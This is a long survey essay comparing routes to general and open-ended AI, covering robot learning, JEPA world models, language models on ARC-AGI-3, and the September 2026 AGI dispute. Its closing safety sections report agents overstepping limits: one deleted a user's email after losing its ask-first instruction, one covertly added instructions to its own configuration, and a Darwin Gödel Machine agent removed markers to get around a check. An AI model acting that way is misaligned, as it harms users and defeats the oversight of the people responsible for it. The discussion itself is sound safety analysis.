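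People also did part of the planning. For picking and placing, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages and the final one, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. In a timed comparison, the program looked only one movement ahead and took 16 seconds to choose each movement. At that speed, choosing the 18 movements allowed for picking and placing would take almost five minutes.

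Looking further ahead is difficult because errors accumulate and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. With ten choices at each step, there are 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 18 movements. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### AMI Labs and a partial convergence

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding, and that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA training method but found that current models are still brittle.

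The later *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) removes some of V-JEPA 2's weaknesses by borrowing from rival systems. It trains a single JEPA both to predict the next state and to propose actions. The robot can carry out these proposals directly or use them as a sensible starting point for its search. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and planning was 32 times faster.

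Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have moved toward world models. π0.7 has an image generator that serves as a simple world model, producing pictures of the next stage of a task. These pictures were critical when the team asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what its training data showed. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether robots should rely more on imitation or on prediction.

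### General, open-ended or many narrow skills?

π0.7 is not narrow in the way that AlphaFold is, because its skills carry over to other tasks and other bodies. Ai and colleagues tested this by removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks. The resulting model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks than one that had lost a random 20%. If π0.7 were only a collection of separate skills, removing recordings of other tasks should have made little difference. The varied recordings may have included close relatives of the test tasks, though, which would weaken this argument.

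Physical Intelligence expects general robot models to overtake specialised ones, as language models overtook specialised language programs. The espresso and laundry results support this. Critics can reply that existing text contained examples of almost everything people do with language, but nobody has recorded most of what people do with their hands, and a robot arm takes hours to collect as much data as a web crawler copies in seconds.

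The main argument for LeCun's approach is that a planner can reach a goal by a movement nobody demonstrated. V-JEPA 2's training never specified grasping as a task, so its predictor is general-purpose, even though its tests covered only simple jobs. But the planner depends on accurate predictions. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because their data contained few larger ones, so the planner also had to stay close to familiar examples.

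Neither approach has yet produced an open-ended robot. People write π0.7's instructions and supply V-JEPA 2's goal pictures. LeCun's 2022 design includes drives that could give a robot reasons to act without instructions, but V-JEPA 2's robot experiment used only perception, prediction and search. Either approach could add self-chosen practice, as in the curiosity experiments, but this would again lead to broken cups and worn motors.

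### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would use identical robots, all running the same pretrained model, in homes the developers had never seen. The homes would contain appliances built for the experiment after the training data was complete, so the robots could not have seen them in training. The robots would be split into four groups, each given the same number of hours. People would record demonstrations for the first group and choose exercises for the second to practise, while the third would choose its own exercises and the fourth would get no further training. Outsiders would then set tasks that none of the teams had seen, and count successes, old skills lost, objects broken and hours of human work.

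To compare imitation with planning, researchers could train a VLA and a JEPA on the same videos and robot recordings, then give each system goals that require movements missing from the data. For example, after training only on boxes with lids that lift, the systems might have to open one with a lid that slides sideways. If the JEPA found the sliding movement and the VLA kept trying to lift the lid, the result would support LeCun's argument for planning.

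The industry's approach would win the first test if the robots learned more from an hour of demonstrations than from an hour of free practice. Self-directed learning would have the stronger case if its robots were still acquiring useful skills months after the other groups had levelled off. If every group did well on the tasks it had practised but no better than the untrained robots on the outsiders' tasks, then all of them would have learned only "a wide set of narrow skills".

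## Large language models as the main rival route

Many researchers used to describe language models as large collections of narrow skills. In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* still argued that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". By September, a language model was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. None of the open-ended programmes has a system as broad, so language models are now their main rival.

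### From predicting words to acting

Developers first train a network on a vast amount of text. The network reads part of a passage and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Suppose the passage is "The plate fell on the tiles and". A network that gives "shattered" a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 1/1,024 has a loss of 10. Grammar alone would also allow "sang" or "melted", so the network can do well only by picking up something about plates and tiles.

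Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggests that a single training task produced such broad ability because language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains much wider abilities. Musser reports this in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

Models trained only to predict text still do poorly on unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even recent models of this kind do badly on the foundation's first test, from 2019, whose puzzles take people about 30 seconds each. Scores rose when models began to reason at length before answering.

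Developers improve this reasoning by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as sums or code. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a programming exercise and two of them work. If a working solution scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. A simple training rule adjusts the model according to how far each score is from that average. It makes the words of the two successes more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and the words of the six failures less likely, with a strength of 0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Habits it learns this way, such as testing a guess before relying on it, can help in many other subjects.

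Developers turn the model into an agent by putting it inside a program called a *harness*. The harness carries out the actions the model outputs, returns the results to it and controls how much of the earlier interaction its input includes. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote harnesses.

### Does "narrow" still fit?

Language models do not fit the usual definition of a narrow system. Like AlphaFold, they are trained on a task fixed in advance, in their case predicting the next word, but they can also translate, write programs and play games. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

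Musser points out that people who lose their language through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess, which counts against language as the basis of human intelligence. This doesn't rule out a machine acquiring other abilities through text.

*ARC-AGI-3* raises a more serious objection, that reasoning models can automate a subject only if their training covered it well and its answers can be checked exactly. If so, a model could seem general because developers had prepared it for so many subjects. To test this, the foundation set up a small game studio to create tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

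### Games without instructions

The studio made 135 games and published 25 of them. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. A model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to work out what the controls do, the rules and what counts as winning.

The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures, because a model that recognised a key could guess that it opened a door. They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

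The test measures how quickly a player learns, as well as whether it wins. If people need *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating people. An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

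The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

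### What the 37-point gap means

In the standard setup, a model sees its past moves and any notes it included in its replies, but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI studied an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI also found that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids.

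OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize later tested Astra in both setups on private games, varying how much the model reasoned before each reply.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
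|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with its memory intact and the least reasoning than with only its notes and the most reasoning. Most of its failures in the standard setup therefore seem to come from losing its earlier ideas rather than being unable to work out the games.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. ARC Prize wants every model to face the same conditions, and thinks a future AGI should cope with the standard setup. On that setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes the two setups. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking. With its reasoning preserved and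 effort at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

Preserving a model's reasoning is also different from helping it with particular games. In one of the foundation's earlier trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed using some of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. Astra's adapter gave it no strategies for particular games.

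*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% when its reasoning was preserved and 70.3% when it was not. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only a small part of that ability. Their rules are deterministic, nothing moves until the player acts, and each game has a fixed winning condition. A household robot, by contrast, has to deal with people who move things while it plans, and nobody can list every condition a well-run kitchen must meet.

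Training on similar tasks could also have inflated the scores, as the foundation believes happened with its first two tests. Google's Gemini 3 once used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle without being given the code, which suggests that similar puzzles were common in its training data. A company could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the private games use many mechanics absent from the public ones, so imitating the public set would help less than it did with the earlier tests.

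The foundation is preparing a fourth test for early 2027. Faisal reports that the test will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

### Paid work and open problems

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests agents on 240 freelance projects that people have paid for. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An agent succeeds if its result meets the standard a client would expect from a commissioned professional.

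When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% in July 2026, with help from a stronger harness. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects.

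In the same announcement, Astra scored about 21%, so a model that could learn almost any of the foundation's games still failed at about four in five freelance projects. Those projects are much longer, and no program can check for an agent whether an animation looks wrong. This fits the older view that models do best where they can check their answers, although the rise in scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months shows that they are also improving where they can't.

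Mathematical proofs can be checked exactly, and in 2026 language models solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that any network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a set of loops that together run along every link exactly twice. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force.

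These proofs show that a language model can do more than repeat what people already know. But mathematicians had stated the problems precisely long before, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the year's results as evidence that AI can work through open problems once somebody has formalised them. The proofs are weaker evidence that a model can find a new problem worth solving.

### Learning that leaves the weights unchanged

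Richard Sutton's main complaint about language models is that they don't learn from experience after release. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*, he says their knowledge is built in when they are designed.

A model can learn after release in a limited sense. Suppose a household assistant detects that the dishwasher leaks on its longest programme. It can use that fact while it remains in the assistant's *context*, the text currently available to it. It can also save the fact in a note and read it next month. Neither changes the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusted, so the assistant can no longer use the fact once it has left the context and the note is lost.

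*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much an agent can do by keeping notes. The agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves. They write down the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and any scripts they might reuse. They scored up to 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card and no training on the test games. AdA adapted to new tasks in a similar way.

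The results therefore weaken Sutton's claim if it means that language models can't learn from consequences at all. Astra tried things and changed its plans based on what happened. With reinforcement learning, these models also no longer learn only from human text, though this learning stops when training ends.

His argument about a working lifetime still stands. ARC-AGI-3 games are separate, so the test doesn't measure whether playing 54 of them makes an agent better at the 55th. Notes also suit facts better than skills. A person could write ten pages about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. An agent with years of notes also has to find the relevant ones. Researchers could measure whether earlier games help by having one agent play all the games in sequence, keeping its notes, and comparing its results on the last games with those of an agent that hadn't played the earlier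 ones.

Defenders of large language models can reply that companies regularly retrain them, and that good notes may be enough between versions. Sutton's alternative, OaK, isn't ready either, because its networks can't yet keep learning reliably.

### World models of a grid and of a kitchen

Yann LeCun objects that a system trained mainly on text has no grounded model of the world with which to predict the effects of its actions. Astra's game play is evidence against the broadest form of this claim. ARC Prize found that Astra kept a compact notation for the objects in a game, their positions and what each control did. A typical entry, "extend8 to3", referred to lengthening a mechanism of a particular colour.

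Astra went further in a separate test with coding tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict patrol movements. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened. This is close to what LeCun wants an agent to do, but Astra built its model from symbols and code, whereas a JEPA learns to predict lists of numbers from video.

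Marcus (2026), who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He considers the robustness of such world models the key question, and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

That concern applies directly to robots. A few lines of code can describe a maze completely, but not how a wet plate will slip in a particular gripper. LeCun's objection remains strong for physical work, where there is much less evidence for language models. But it no longer supports the view that language models can't build and use a model of an unfamiliar world that is simple enough to write down.

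### Finding a goal and having one

Ben Goertzel thinks current language models lack the self-organising goals he wants for Hyperon. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for such goals, although "goal-setting" is one of the four abilities it is meant to test. A designer has already decided how each game is won, and Astra is instructed to win. It has to discover what winning requires, but not decide whether the game is worth playing.

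A developer can ask a model to invent its own goals and let it run. OmegaClaw does something similar when it starts running without a message from anyone. The model can then propose projects endlessly, but nobody has shown that such goals develop over months into something its developers hadn't in effect asked for. The 2026 results barely weaken Goertzel's objection, though it matters less to a company that wants an agent to keep doing its bookkeeping rather than pursue goals of its own.

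Goertzel also told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark may be true of his own use of the model, but it isn't true of language models in general, which have settled famous conjectures in the past year. It is harder to say whether the proofs show a creative spark, because they required new arguments but people had chosen the questions.

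### Novelty and its price

Sakana AI (2026) argued in September that current systems "falter badly in the face of genuinely novel situations". Two weeks earlier, Astra had scored 99.9% on games carefully designed to be novel. ARC Prize had expected that an AI might finish such games but would need many more moves than people. But it found that once the best models understand a game, they usually play about as efficiently as humans.

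Sakana AI's claim is therefore out of date as a general statement. A narrower version is still plausible, because all ARC games have the same grid, a few controls and a hidden way to win. Fable 5.2 failed more than half of the Remote Labor Index projects, but those are ordinary commercial jobs, so its failures are weak evidence about how it handles novel tasks. A better test would change the form of the task as well as its rules, for example by moving an agent from a grid to a negotiation.

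Sakana AI also says that animals learn continuously and need far less data and energy, and the 2026 results don't help the case for language models on this point. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. These figures are prices, not measures of energy use, and Astra's price could fall. But the testers had read only a tiny fraction of the enormous amount of text Astra needed before its first game.

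Sakana AI wants research into alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, even if the transformer reaches AGI. Its chief technology officer, Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer, doubts that more data and computing power will be enough.

### Are language models open-ended now?

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that foundation models were not open-ended, mainly because their training data was fixed. They also thought planning tasks showed that the models were bad at producing solutions that were both new and correct. Astra's plans and the year's proofs have made the second point outdated.

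The main argument still holds for a model trained once on a fixed dataset and used without tools, but it doesn't describe the systems of 2026 very well. Hughes and colleagues had already made an exception for a model that recombines ideas in its context with the help of "some external measure of validity". A game that reports a completed level and a program that checks proofs both provide such a measure.

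Large language models may now meet the definition of open-endedness for a while. A mathematician reading a series of machine-written proofs might keep being surprised and keep learning until the proofs became too strange to follow, even if they were all correct.

But much of the novelty of 2026 came from new models. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 in a few months, and its staff decided what to train and when. The process that kept producing surprises therefore included OpenAI's staff and computers. To show that a single model is open-ended, someone would have to run it for a long time with its notes and tools and see whether its discoveries level off, as AdA's did. The ARC-AGI-3 games can't show this because each game ends.

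### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for *GPT-6 Astra*. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had been reached. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that AGI had arrived.

The AGI Society, which represents the research community that popularised the term, replied within days. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It therefore checks Astra's results against many proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The evidence covered several kinds of ability, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others.

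The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A more powerful internal model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. A claim that Astra is AGI must be based on what Astra itself can do. The society included a proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

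Other measurements of Astra conflicted. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's combined index put Astra ahead of 267 other models, while Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as its predecessor and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five published figures after the launch. The firm said scores normally vary by a few percentage points between runs.

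The people behind ARC-AGI-3 drew a mixed conclusion. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, but his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI, so testing would not settle it. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read much less and would still learn and reason better. By his standard, Astra would fall short even if it passed every test on the AGI Society's list.

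## How the programmes compare

The table below compares the programmes with one another and with AlphaFold, a conventional narrow system. If a programme has several systems, the last column gives the result with the clearest evidence.

| Programme | Who sets the goals | When learning happens | What people build in | Role of robots | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (narrow baseline) | People | Before use | Facts about geometry, a scoring formula, known protein shapes | None | Median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method |
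| NARS | People; the system derives subgoals | Throughout use | A logic and a way of dividing attention | A few demonstrations | Balanced a pole about as well after two reversals of its controls as before |
| OpenCog Hyperon | People, though the design aims for goals that form by themselves | Throughout use in the design; OmegaClaw only adds to its memory | Several kinds of reasoning, a shared memory, now also a language model | Mostly planned | A working chat agent, without a controlled comparison |
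| Alberta Plan and OaK | People choose the reward; the agent should choose its subgoals | At every time step | A general way of learning | A source of real-time experience | Networks that stayed able to learn through long series of tasks |
| Evolutionary search | People choose the score; POET creates its own courses | During the search | Rules for varying and keeping candidates, later also a language model | Mostly simulated bodies | An agent that rewrote its own code and went from 20% to 50% on programming tasks |
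| Agents in generated worlds | People, or models that propose tasks | Mostly before use; AdA then adapts through memory | A simulator and, in SIMA 2, a language model | A hoped-for application | AdA improved over repeated attempts at least as steeply as people on most of 30 new tasks |
| Robots that choose their own goals | The robot, among kinds of goal that people or a language model supply | During practice | Object tracking and basic movements | Central | Poppy learned to move a toy robot with a joystick that nobody had told it was a tool |
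| Robots trained on large datasets | People | Before use | Huge numbers of recordings, usually a pretrained model | Central | π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar arms about as reliably as experienced operators |
| Large language models | People | Before use, then only through context and notes | Vast amounts of text and exercises with checkable answers | Optional | Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis |

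The results in the last column come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the programmes. Still, the systems with the widest skills do most of their learning before use and take their goals from people, while those that learn throughout use or choose their own goals have mostly worked in small worlds. Part of this difference is due to funding, since language models have received far more than NARS or OaK.

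### One principle or many mechanisms

Nearly all the programmes end up with systems of several parts, and they disagree mainly about whether people should design those parts or a learning process should produce them. Goertzel combines several kinds of reasoning, and LeCun's design has six modules. Wang extends a single logic, but his system, NARS, also needs a scheme for attention. Sutton wants a single way of learning, but his OaK architecture needs options, models and a planner. Language models get much of their breadth from predicting text, but they need a harness before they can act.

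In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, Rosenbloom (2025) finds drawbacks in both generative systems, such as language models, and cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind built largely from symbols. He separates a system's *architecture*, its fixed structures and processes, from its *content*, the knowledge and skills it acquires. A few equations can describe a generative architecture, but its content is a large set of numbers that is very hard to explain. A cognitive architecture is often harder to describe with general laws, but people can read much more of its content.

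A simple learning principle moves complexity from the design into what the system learns. NARS and Hyperon have an advantage here because people can inspect their beliefs one by one. OmegaClaw loses some of this advantage because a language model makes its main decisions.

### Human data, and a component many now share

Language models and π0.7 depend on prepared human data, whereas AlphaZero needed only the rules of its games, and Sutton wants agents to do without such data altogether. A programme can avoid human data and still rely heavily on people. For example, POET used no recordings, but its designers chose the obstacles and the scoring method.

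Hughes and colleagues think a fixed dataset, however large, is unlikely to teach a model to be open-ended. People rarely keep a full record of how an idea developed, so the data contains the finished invention but little of the process behind it. They propose a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and adds the results to its own data, using a foundation model to judge what people would find interesting. A search that starts from nothing needs another source for this judgement.

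Several programmes have adopted this combination. A language model chooses OmegaClaw's actions, proposes changes to the Darwin Gödel Machine, plays games in SIMA 2 and invents exercises for RATs. π0.7 started from a model trained on images and text. OaK and the core of NARS are exceptions. Rosenbloom observes that cognitive architectures currently match the breadth of generative systems only if they include something like a generative component.

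This convergence makes the programmes harder to judge separately. If OmegaClaw solves a problem, the language model alone may explain the success, and a better model can improve several rival programmes at once. It also means that the open-ended part of OmegaClaw, the Darwin Gödel Machine and RATs is outside the language model, which stays fixed while they run. Whatever they accumulate has to go into notes, programs or a library of skills. Sutton expects that this will not be enough and that the network itself must keep changing.

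### Where experience comes from, and what stays fixed

Agents can get far more experience from simulators than from the physical world, but the physical world has details that nobody had to program. Few researchers reject either source completely, and much of the dispute is about who or what should build the simulator. Engineers wrote XLand, a neural network generates Genie's worlds, and Javed wants the agent to learn its own simulator.

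The choice also affects how much damage exploration can do. An agent in XLand can start again after destroying an object, but a robot that breaks a cup can't undo the damage. Hughes and colleagues warn that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts immediately on what it discovers. They noted in 2024 that the leading examples still ran in narrow simulations.

Programmes that let goals change usually keep a higher-level objective fixed. In OaK it is the reward, in LeCun's design it is a built-in cost, and in POET the walkers' task is always to cross the course. Goertzel would like even the highest-level goals to change eventually.

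A fixed reward gives people a standard for judging new behaviour, but it can also prevent an agent from discovering a better standard. For example, a household robot rewarded for clear tables may find many ways to clear them without ever learning that the family would rather keep its half-finished jigsaw. A robot that could revise its reward might learn this, or it might decide that tables do not matter. An outside observer would need some other standard to tell which change was an improvement.

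### Frameworks for comparing designs

According to de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, researchers had no formal way of stating how AGI architectures relate to one another. They propose one based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. They describe an architecture by three things:

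- which modules it has and how they may connect;
- what forms its knowledge can take and how that knowledge can change;
- which conditions a working agent must satisfy to count as an example of the architecture.

They illustrate the difference between modules and knowledge with a doctor who observes a patient, chooses a treatment and evaluates the outcome. When a new disease appears with familiar symptoms, the doctor may have to split one diagnosis into two, which changes the doctor's knowledge but not this routine. Two machines could likewise share a routine but organise their knowledge very differently.

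De los Riscos and colleagues apply the method to ordinary reinforcement learning, a version of it that reasons about causes, a schema-based approach, and AIXI. A mapping between two architectures can show exactly what they share and what one adds. For example, it could show whether the critic in LeCun's design has the same function as an OaK agent's estimate of future reward. It cannot show which agent would learn to clear a table sooner, because an architecture here excludes the particular algorithms and models. So far the framework mainly covers this abstract level, and linking it to measured performance is still planned.

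*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published book (Kriuk, 2026), offers a less formal scheme with three tests: how many tasks a system covers, whether it adapts without people retuning it, and whether it can change its own structure. Kriuk thinks scale has brought great progress on coverage but almost none on structure, since a language model does not turn into a decision tree when a problem suits one. A language model can still write a decision tree, however, just as GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding programs while playing a maze game. The three tests are still worth separating, because OaK aims mainly at adaptation and structure and has hardly any coverage yet.

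### Why there is no fair head-to-head test

Rosenbloom's distinction between architecture and content explains much of the difficulty. An architecture without content shows little behaviour to test, except perhaps the early stages of learning. Comparing a newly started NARS with GPT-6 Astra would mostly measure what Astra had learned from its training text. Giving both systems the same text would not be fair either, because NARS has no proven way to process that much.

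The systems also need different inputs. ONA reasons about statements in Narsese, OaK's test agent was given its exact square on a grid, and π0.7 uses camera images. Someone could write software to translate between these forms, but good translation software would do part of the task itself. For example, when ONA answered questions about shapes, a neural network had already identified the shapes.

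Even on a shared test, the result can depend on whether score or cost is compared. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a puzzle-solving program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger say this is on par with the top three systems of 2025 and over 5,000 times cheaper. However, those three systems were scored on private puzzles, so the claim of equal skill is doubtful. The difference in puzzles is much less likely to explain such a large gap in cost.

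A fairer test would require each programme to enter one version with a common language model and, where possible, one without. It would also include the same language model in a plain harness, to show what the rest of each design adds. The organisers would limit computing power, practice and human help separately, since nobody knows how to compare, for example, pages of text with hours using a robot arm. Outsiders would set the tasks and keep adding new kinds, and a narrow program for each task would provide a baseline.

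The test would also have to last a long time. Suppose one system solves 60 tasks out of 100 at the start and gains one a month, while another solves 10 and gains four a month. The second overtakes the first after about 17 months, so the first would win a three-month contest. Goertzel's proposed suite would measure learning and forgetting in a similar way, but it is meant to compare versions of Hyperon. Nobody has yet had a strong reason to pay for a long contest among rivals, and the researchers would still disagree about how to weigh present skill against continued learning.

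### Checking a system that keeps changing

People can check a narrow system against its specification. AlphaFold's task is to predict the positions of atoms, which laboratories can measure, and the network does not change after the test. There is no complete list of what an open-ended system will produce, so people cannot check all of it in advance.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, a 2025 position paper revised for a 2026 conference, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues express this problem as a formula. The estimated risk of a future product A is

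R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where h(A) is the harm it would do, M_t is what the observer has learned by time *t*, and E means the expected value. A product counts as acceptably safe if R_t(A) is no higher than a chosen limit. The difficulty is that one product may pass while a later one exceeds the limit. If a household robot passes a safety review when it can open only cupboards, that says little about what it will do once it can open the oven.

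Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition, because the novelty condition requires ever less predictable products. They also list weaker control, drifting goals, irreproducible results, wasted resources and harm to society as risks. Their last concern is that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They give no proof of this trade-off, and better checking tools could presumably improve safety without slowing the system. The trade-off is more plausible when the capacity for checking is fixed. If a team can examine 20 new skills a day and the system produces 200, the team must slow the system or leave most of the skills unexamined.

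Their examples come from OpenClaw, the agent program that OmegaClaw set out to improve on. One agent had been told to ask before acting on a user's email, but it lost that instruction when the program condensed its memory, and it began deleting messages. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Neither agent was fully open-ended, which suggests that some of these risks appear as soon as an agent has a lasting memory and can edit its own instructions.

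### Goals at one remove

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why open-ended search is hard to control in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents want. In ordinary machine learning, the reward usually represents the designer's aim directly, but in open-ended search it is often only a guess about what will achieve that aim. For example, a designer hoping for intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, as evolution does.

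The agents may then acquire desires that match neither. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit in this mismatch, because people can question their inherited drives and pursue justice or knowledge, which a strict effort to maximise offspring would eliminate. Designers might therefore want agents to outgrow the reward that produced them, whereas most safety research tries to keep an agent's goals close to the intended ones. Evolution does not show which approach is better, because the same freedom from the original incentive led to both addiction and the pursuit of justice.

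Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether the broad results of such a search are predictable. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again, human-level intelligence would probably not appear, but the evidence on whether evolution repeats itself is mixed. Researchers can rerun a computer search far more easily than evolution. All three ordinary runs of POET solved extremely challenging courses, so one could have predicted the level of difficulty without predicting any particular course. Three runs in a simple world are little evidence, but more runs could show which dangers recur.

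### Does learnability make a system safer?

The learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition partly answers the charge of unpredictability. If a system's products become too complex for people to learn from, it is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that any open-ended system worth building should be able to help its human observers keep learning from it, and that making it understandable is therefore part of making it useful.

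The novelty condition applies to an observer who stops watching, and the learnability condition to one who continues. In the simplest open-ended system, the prediction error equals the number of products the observer has missed. An inspector who stops after the 50th product has an error of 50 when predicting the 100th, while one who watches until the 99th has an error of 1. Novelty is therefore a reason not to rely on a single test before release, but learnability suggests that continual inspection can help.

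However, learnability does not guarantee safety. If observers can no longer learn from a machine, it stops counting as open-ended but may keep running. Observers also choose what to learn about, so an engineer might understand the wings of each new aircraft perfectly and overlook a fault in its fuel tank. Even when a system meets the definition, people may not have time to watch it. Hughes and colleagues accept that steering open-ended systems is an unsolved problem, since these systems often have no clear objective to adjust and are unpredictable by design.

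Limits can sometimes make a system safe even when nobody can predict what it will do. If a walker tosses a coin before each step, nobody can predict where the walker will be after 100 steps, but it cannot be more than 100 steps from the start, and a fence could reduce that distance. Sheth and colleagues suggest similar limits, such as isolated test environments and a rule that keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. But a fixed limit may eventually leave nothing new to find. If the limit is widened, someone has to judge each new area, and a capable agent may look for ways around the limit, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it removed the markers.

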